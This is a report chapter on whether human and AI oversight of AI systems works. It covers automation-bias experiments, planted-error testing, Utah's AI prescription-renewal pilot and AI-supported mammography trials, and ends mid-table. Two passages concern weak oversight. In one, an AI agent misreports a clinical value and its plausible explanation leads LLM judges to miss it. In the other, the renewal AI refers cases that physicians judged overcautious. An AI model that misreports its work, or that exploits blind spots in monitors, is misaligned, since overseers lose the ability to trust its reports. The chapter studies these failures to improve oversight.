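Under Article 14, overseers are expected to notice when a system malfunctions. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment that tested this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in stages from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

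In the last stage all the advice was wrong, and physicians correctly overruled it in about 58% of cases. That is far better than always following it, but poor for a safeguard. The figure may also overstate how well they would check a system that is usually right, because someone who meets one error in fifty has far fewer chances to become suspicious. At the start, physicians would have scored 90% by simply following the system, so they relied on it too little then and too much later.

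The experiment tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Few real systems drop from 90% to 0% in an afternoon. A slow decline would probably be harder for one physician to notice, though a hospital that compares the system's advice with final diagnoses over thousands of patients might detect it.

### Bad advice and lost doubt

An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can often do enough by feeling unsure and sending the case to someone else. In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi tested how AI advice affects that feeling of doubt. According to IBM Think, IBM's online magazine, they asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose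 questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that its reliability could not justify following its advice.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, AI advice lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% and raised average confidence from 30% to 76%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The effect persisted when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it now does in many search engines and office programs.

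Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones made them slightly more cautious and accurate. In one comparison that The Next Web reports, the share of "I don't know" responses rose from 3% to 8%. But the stakes were small, and most people have no reason to care about details such as a uniform in a film. Capraro and his colleagues also picked the questions to make the model fail, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence of the effect in ordinary use. The loss of doubt matters more for oversight, because a procedure for escalating uncertain cases will catch very little if the AI's advice has already removed the staff's doubts.

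### Answering first

One possible remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This forces them to think about the case and gives them something to compare the advice with. Earlier research found that it can reduce overreliance, but the newer evidence is discouraging. In the heart-sound experiment, the group that formed its own view first did no better overall than the physicians who saw the advice straight away. In the last stage it was less accurate, at 52% compared with 65%, though with 48 people in total, that gap could be partly chance.

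Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles, then showed them a simulated AI system's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and let them change their own. The AI's advice was right half the time. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label matched the advice (high confidence for a right answer, low for a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed.

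Everyone in this study answered first, so it cannot show whether answering first helped. It does show that having one's own answer is weak protection against an AI's confident mistake. This is a serious limitation because several leading models state near-certainty for answers that are often wrong.

### Evidence without a verdict

A more promising approach is to give the checker material to judge but hide the AI's conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind, where human raters and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The AI fact-checker, which had a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time.

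The researchers first divided the work by confidence. They kept the AI's rating for most sentences and gave people the 280 where its confidence was lowest. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then gave the human raters an assistant for these sentences. When it showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations, people improved where the AI was right and did not get worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

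This is one of the few arrangements in which people and AI together clearly beat either alone. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful. The division of labour also depends on the AI being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues tried similar rules on a wider range of questions. Across 260 combinations of question set, model and confidence measure, the results averaged 0.3 points below those from using people or AI alone, whichever was better. Fact-checking may suit the method unusually well because a quotation from a good source can settle whether a claim is true.

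Another option is to present the case for both answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that, in one of their two studies, this made people more accurate where the model was wrong, but neither of the methods they tested had an overall advantage. Such help makes checkers less accurate where the model was right, so whether it is worth using depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

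### Warnings

Under the Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias, so it matters whether awareness changes what they do. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. Participants imagined they were clinicians and sorted tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The disease was fictional and the task was easy. A simulated AI system advised them on 60 samples, making the same kind of mistake each time, and then they classified 25 more without its advice.

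In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that the system was wrong 20% of the time and others read that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read the first statement followed fewer of the wrong suggestions, even though the two statements mean the same thing. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also helped. Both changes are easy to make, and a provider could make the first by rewriting a sentence in the manual.

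But the third experiment, in which participants judged which of two colours there was more of, included a group that worked without AI. Even participants who had been warned that the AI could be wrong made more errors than that group. A company that gives its overseers a training slide about automation bias may meet the wording of Article 14 without making them much better at detecting errors.

### Planting errors

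The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. Neely suggests that any executive who claims human oversight as a safeguard should add known errors to the material being reviewed and measure how many the reviewers find. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons that aren't in the bags.

Waiting for real errors takes much longer than planting them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites a study in which 1.47% of cases in AI-written clinical summaries contained hallucinations, and notes that such rates are low enough to escape a reader's attention but still add up. Estimating a detection rate to within ten percentage points requires about 100 errors. At 1.47%, reviewers would have to go through about 6,800 cases to encounter that many, and someone more reliable than the reviewers would first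 have to find all the errors. Planting 100 errors produces the same estimate in a few weeks, because the organisation already knows where they are.

Tests with planted errors may overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if the person who writes them thinks only of obvious mistakes, and reviewers may look harder when errors are more common. Somebody also has to remove every planted error before it reaches a patient or a customer.

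These problems seem manageable, and the alternative is to know nothing about d. A planted-error test would give Green much of what he asked for, because an agency could publish the result before adopting the system. Nothing in the Act prevents a regulator from treating such a result as evidence that oversight is "effective". The test could also show that some oversight is good enough. People working alone caught about nine in ten unsafe robot plans, so Green's claim that people cannot do the job is too general.

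### A second AI as the checker

A second model can check output all day at little cost and does not get bored. It helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while each model's errors correlated with those of unassisted people at 0.41.

According to the published accuracies, Sonnet was wrong on 33% of the test questions. Gemini was right on about 24% of those. It was only slightly less accurate than Sonnet overall, so it would have been right on about 65% if the two models' errors had been independent. Groups of unassisted people were right on about 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, but people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions were right on only 20.6%, no better than Gemini. Seeing an AI's suggestions can thus remove most of the advantage of having a person check its work.

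How well an AI judge does also depends on what it can see. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents working with patients' files and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold overdose or a missing laboratory check. Six freely available models then judged the originals and the copies separately. The study measured how much more often a judge objected to a faulty copy than to its original, because counting only the errors caught would give a perfect score to a judge that objects to everything.

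Judges that saw only the final answer could not tell faulty copies from correct originals, and objected to 56% of the originals. Errors that left the answer unchanged could not be detected this way. When judges saw the agent's actions and the hospital system's responses, they objected to faulty copies about 75 percentage points more often than to originals, and to only 6% to 8% of the originals. Adding the agent's explanation did not help overall, and it made judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a clinical value. They too may have been reassured by a plausible account. MedGemma, a model with medical training, did worse than the general model it was based on and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

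Even a false-alarm rate of 7% is a burden when errors are rare. If the agent makes an error in 2% of its tasks, about four in five of the judge's alarms will be false. A person then has to separate the real errors from the false alarms, which brings back the original problem with more doubtful cases.

Combining the AI judges with an ordinary program that checked each step against the full patient record gave the best result, catching 97% of the planted errors. That figure is probably too high, because Ghafouri had used the same program to choose the correct originals. The program could also check only tasks for which someone had written down the rules. But it makes different mistakes from a language model, as a second checker needs to. Where the rules are clear, as with doses or required laboratory tests, a simple program may be a better second checker than another language model.

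### Losing the skill to check

An overseer who can override a system also has to know what to do instead. People who rarely do the work themselves may lose that knowledge. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can highlight suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of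 648. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Critics doubt that lost skill is the explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres' workload nearly doubled over the same period. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the system arrived, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors would also miss more growths. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The study also did not assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random.

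The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. If the system helps doctors find growths, as earlier trials suggest, something else had probably lowered detection in both groups. The cause could be heavier workloads, a change in the patients, or a loss of skill that the system only partly made up for, and these figures cannot show which.

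Vicente and Matute's work suggests a quicker way for AI to affect unaided judgement. In one of their earlier experiments, people who had worked with a biased system kept making its mistakes after it was gone. They had learned the wrong rule from the system within a single session, which is hardly long enough for a skill to decay. An overseer who had learned such a rule would fail even at a review without AI, because the system's errors would look correct.

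Both risks give organisations a reason to keep some work free of AI. A clinic could have each doctor do a fixed share of examinations unaided and track the results over time. This would preserve some practice and reveal any decline. To find out whether the Polish result was due to lost skill, researchers would need to assign some doctors to use AI and others not to, keep their workloads equal, and test both groups without AI over a period much longer than three months.

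## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

The EU's AI Act requires people to keep overseeing high-risk systems. Utah is testing whether AI prescription renewals can eventually take effect without a physician reviewing each one first. In January 2026, it became the first American state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39. The plan is for physicians to review every renewal at first and only a small sample later. In August 2026, they were still reviewing all of them.

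### What Utah waived

Strictly speaking, neither state nor federal law allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test products the rules would block. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

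For 12 months, the state's licensing division will not treat these renewals as unlicensed practice or discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on one. The AI counts as meeting the state's rules on taking a patient's history remotely if it follows the steps in Doctronic's proposal. It does not have to keep medical records that patients can obtain. Privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply, and injured patients can still sue. Utah cannot waive federal law, but the Associated Press reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

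The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list still includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and statins, although the office notes in the same memo that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins.

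### From request to pharmacy

A patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the old label or pill bottle. The AI checks that the name in the photo matches the patient's and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and monitoring tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal, which goes to the patient's pharmacy labeled as AI-generated.

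The AI must refer the request to a physician if:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines
- the information conflicts
- the patient may have a complication from the drug

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a physician. In *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026), a reporter tried to renew a drug that would normally qualify, but the system refused and transferred the request to a video visit.

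Several of these triggers depend on what patients report, and people in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots often left out important symptoms. A fixed list of questions should draw out more symptoms than an open chat window. But a patient who doesn't connect black stools with a blood thinner may still say no when asked about side effects. In its May memo, the Office proposed that the AI ask patients on three blood thinners about specific signs of bleeding, recent procedures and new painkillers, and refer anyone who answers yes.

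### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces supervision in steps.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Phase 1 is direct supervision, and the later phases are after-the-fact audits. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Fortune (2026) both report a stricter first phase than the signed agreement describes, with physicians reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement has nine drug classes, so this would mean 2,250 reviews before the AI worked alone in all of them. The signed text mentions only the first 250 patients, although the Office's director can amend the plan in writing.

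Accounts of Phase 2 also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the AI, but its agreement with the state sets no minimum score for moving to Phase 2. The state has promised only that the AI must first show "consistent safety". According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in Phase 1 in August. The agreement's 12 months, counted from the signatures, end in late October 2026. The state can extend it once, by up to a year. Without an extension, almost no time would remain to test renewals that no physician has approved in advance.

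### What the reviewing physicians found

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

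Some accounts give a higher figure. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it recommended renewal. Fierce Healthcare traces the number to the state's data sheet. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary.

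For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI referred the case and the physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

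The 91% agreement rate is a fairer summary than 97%, because second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first had doubted, which could raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the cases that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some. In about 6% of the AI's recommendations, the first physician had doubts and the second did not. If the two were equally strict, and the second judged each case afresh, the second would also doubt about 6% that the first approved, and both would approve only about 85%.

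The same assumption implies that two physicians would agree with each other on about 88% of the AI's recommendations. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and the 88% figure makes this plausible. Doctronic's system also did more than approve every request. It matched the first physician's view in about 85% of all requests, whereas a program that recommended every renewal would have matched it in about 74%.

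### Why agreement is not patient safety

The reviewing physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new illness, or the patient forgot to mention it, the physician and the AI could both approve a dangerous renewal, which would count as a success in the data. Finding such errors would require examining the patient or comparing the interview with the patient's full medical record.

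Experiments on people who check AI suggest that physicians may also approve too readily when they are shown a recommendation. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warns that physician supervision could become "rubber-stamp approval". Physicians questioned 9% of the recommendations, which suggests that they read the cases, but this figure does not show how many errors they missed. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which would be more informative if it included planted errors.

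An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight, so one over an unnecessary blood test counts as much as one over a drug that would have caused a haemorrhage. Doctronic rates the risk in each disagreement, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the pilot, lists none above "minor-to-moderate". Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. These results are reassuring about the AI and a physician working together, but they are much weaker evidence about the AI alone, because physicians could stop its mistakes before they reached a patient.

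The evidence from before the launch had similar problems. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which again measured agreement. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

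### What 250 reviews can show

Even if reviewers caught every serious error, 250 renewals would be too few to rule out rare ones. If each renewal independently has the same probability p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 250 renewals is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. Observing 250 renewals with no serious errors therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 1.2%, or one in 84. An error with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each renewal would not occur in a set of 250 about 78% of the time (0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78).

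| Renewals reviewed, with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 99% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

The third row approximates Phases 1 and 2 combined, assuming one renewal per patient. The first row shows why it matters whether the limit is 250 patients or 250 renewals in each class. If 5% of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner, physicians will have reviewed only about a dozen blood-thinner renewals before the AI starts issuing them without prior review. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would be much better, but physicians would still usually miss a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 renewals in only one class.

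These figures are optimistic because real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only half, the upper bound after 250 clean reviews doubles to about 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Some of the 87 overcautious referrals per 1,000 would then become approvals, but so might some of the 193 appropriate ones, and the earlier reviews would provide little evidence of how often that happened.

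In Phase 3, cases would accumulate faster, but reviewers would find problems later. The founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. If one in 1,000 renewals had a serious error, 20,000 renewals would include about 20 serious errors. A random 5% sample would miss all of them about 36% of the time, and a 10% sample about 12% of the time. A monthly review may also come after a patient has finished a 30-day supply.

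It probably makes sense to remove prior review one drug at a time, because the cost of an error varies by drug. Suppose a review costs 10 dollars and catches 80% of serious errors, and one renewal in 1,000 has such an error. The review is then worthwhile if the average serious error costs more than 12,500 dollars. A major bleed could easily cost that much, but an unnecessary renewal of vitamin E will not. It therefore makes little sense to end prior review for both drugs at the same time because 250 patients have used the system.

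The Office proposed some steps towards this in its May memo. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and require physician visits at set intervals for patients on certain blood thinners or long-term prednisone. Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test.

### How renewals work without AI

Critics wanted Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record, which might reveal failing kidneys, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. In its memo, the Office replies that many renewals already happen without the full record. In ordinary clinics, covering clinicians often approve queues of requests with little review of each. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions, usually without access to patients' earlier records. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of most drugs without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or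 the quantity last dispensed.

This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with a physician who knows the patient and reads every file. But the Office concedes that it is not "a complete defense". An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The Office also accepts that past records matter most for long-term illness, which is the pilot's main use.

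The Office considered requiring patients to either allow access to their records or have a free video visit, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one and note why any decline. One reason is that an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could shut out people who need the service most. The Office also argues that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. That argument is weak because the list includes metformin and blood thinners, and the Office itself proposes requiring laboratory results for some of the listed drugs.

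The benefits, like the risks, are uncertain. The Office cites an estimate linking 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. But his examples included being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewal does not solve. In its status update, the Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

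Comparing the AI directly with ordinary clinics would help answer both questions. The state could mix the AI's renewals with the clinics' renewals, remove anything that reveals the source, and have independent physicians judge them against the patients' full records. If the clinics approved just as many doubtful renewals, the case for the AI would be much stronger. Following both groups of patients for several months would show whether the AI's patients missed fewer doses or had more complications, but the state would need to assign patients at random to be confident that the AI caused any difference.

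### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. They warned that a patient who keeps renewing without this assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

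The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They added that the Board has an advisory role and that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

The officials' reply addresses the immediate danger better than it addresses the Board's larger objection. While physicians approve every renewal, suspending the pilot would prevent few errors and would stop the collection of data that both sides need. But officials also wrote that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care", and a few months of agreement rates could not establish that. Physician review in Phase 1 also does not resolve doubts about Phases 2 and 3.

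The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, focused on that transition in a letter to the Board on 25 June. It argued that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish" that the AI is safe to use independently. The College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or works worse for some groups of patients. Until that evidence exists, it opposes any move to autonomous renewals. This position seems better than immediate suspension, because it sets conditions that Doctronic could meet.

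People could also misuse the system deliberately. According to the Office's status update, outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave (red teaming) found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The finding about typical users is less reassuring when people set out to deceive the system, and agreement rates from ordinary requests can't show how well it resists them.

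### Liability and widening scope

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her concerns that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch and no plan for independent evaluation afterwards. She also worried that doctors and patients would lose a useful point of contact, because physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for check-ups. The agreement limits the number of renewals without a visit, but the limit varies by drug.

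Mello also objected that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The Office later found a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The change matters because it is unclear who is responsible when the physician named on a prescription has never seen the case, whereas the person who signs a court filing is answerable for a false citation in it.

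Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but an insurer pays only if the company is liable to the patient. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether a company in this position has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor.

She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor wins approval for a narrow product and then expands it with less scrutiny. Doctronic's founders have told Fortune that they hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics, and Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes. A good record on renewals would be weak evidence that the system can be trusted with either. Choosing an antibiotic requires a diagnosis, whereas a renewal starts from a clinician's earlier decision.

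### Decisions since the dispute

The state has since accepted several of the criticisms. Its slides for the Board list an outside check of Doctronic's data, better access to medical records, clearer terms on liability, and the removal of one drug. They also name Mello as a member of a new advisory group. The Office has set up a working group with the Board, according to Fierce Healthcare, and has asked the Board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

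Other states may soon face the same choices. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, which, like Texas, lets companies test products under relaxed rules. The law firm Hooper Lundy thinks disputes like Utah's could follow in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, where it is still unsettled which agency oversees clinical AI.

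## AI readers in breast cancer screening

Swedish researchers tested a cut in human review of mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on about 106,000 women before suggesting that screening programmes consider it. Their trial, MASAI, used a narrow AI system that estimates how likely a mammogram is to show cancer. Utah's plan would make a similar cut after the first 250 patients, letting an AI renew prescriptions without a physician's prior approval.

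### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. If they find something suspicious, a consensus meeting can decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, even though more than 99% of mammograms lead to no cancer diagnosis, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

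*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how MASAI used a risk score to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. The AI system, version 1.7.0 of the commercial product Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. The manufacturer had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms should receive each score.

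| Risk score | Radiologists | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | No |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Yes |
| 10 (high) | Two | Yes |

Radiologists could see the AI's score from the start, but its marks stayed hidden until the radiologists turned them on at the end of their reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to lead radiologists to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high ones. Radiologists were instructed to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

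A computer randomly assigned women to this procedure or to standard double reading without AI. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. They knew which group they were reading, so they may have been more careful with one than the other.

### Cancers found, recalls and workload

The first results, in 2023, covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists with AI detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for those without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results were good evidence that detection was no lower with AI, even though the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

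Hernström and colleagues published the results for all the women in 2025.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that were false alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, and produced only seven more false alarms. AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, but it may not have reduced radiologists' time by the same proportion.

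The radiologists contributed a good deal to this result by recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women in the extra-high-risk group. Recalling all 655 automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

The number of cancers a screening programme detects does not show how many it missed, because a woman with a missed cancer gets the same clear result as a healthy woman. The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening, is closer to a count of errors. These cancers also tend to be aggressive, so missing them matters. Finding more harmless growths would raise a programme's detection count without reducing its interval cancers.

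MASAI's main result therefore required at least two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI procedure "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20% increase. They narrowly did so, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

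Most interval cancers are not reading errors, so this test is less strict than it sounds. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms from 119 Swiss cases of interval cancer, and the radiologists found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. If the share in Sweden is similar, a procedure that missed 50% more of the visible cancers would raise the interval rate by only about 16%, and MASAI's results do not rule out an increase of that size. The best estimate still suggests that fewer cancers were missed with AI, and the AI group also had fewer large and invasive interval cancers.

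Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer than the fall in interval cancers, but its value depends partly on whether the extra detections were worth making. If screening had detected 262 cancers in the AI group, as it did in the control group, the lower number of interval cancers would have raised sensitivity only to about 76%.

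### Whether the extra cancers mattered

Overdiagnosis means finding cancers that would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime, so treating them only does harm. Because women were assigned at random, the two MASAI groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet detected and interval cancers add up to about 420 with AI and 355 without. The extra 65 must be some mixture of chance, overdiagnosis, and cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening. If most are cancers found earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

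It seems too early to say whether the extra detections in the AI group reflect real benefit or overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, which means they had not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. None of this increase was in the lowest grade of in situ cancer. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the pattern suggests real benefit. The panel may be right, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

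### Germany's larger study

The German study PRAIM included more women than MASAI but provides weaker evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, with or without software from Vara, a German company that employs some of the researchers.

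Vara's software labelled about 57% of mammograms "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert, showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

After statistical adjustment, screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 detected without it. Recall rates were about the same. But about 60% of the extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a larger concern here than in MASAI.

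The adjustment was necessary because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used Vara's viewer for mammograms already labelled normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of about 8%. Adjusting upwards makes sense because the radiologists' habit made the AI look worse, but more than half of the reported gain comes from the statistical model. MASAI needed no such adjustment because neither the radiologists nor the women chose the group.

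### What made the assessment possible

MASAI could answer its question because the system and the task met five conditions. A general LLM seldom meets all of them.

| Condition | AI in breast screening | General LLM |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed task | It scores mammograms for cancer risk | No, unless an organisation confines it to one |
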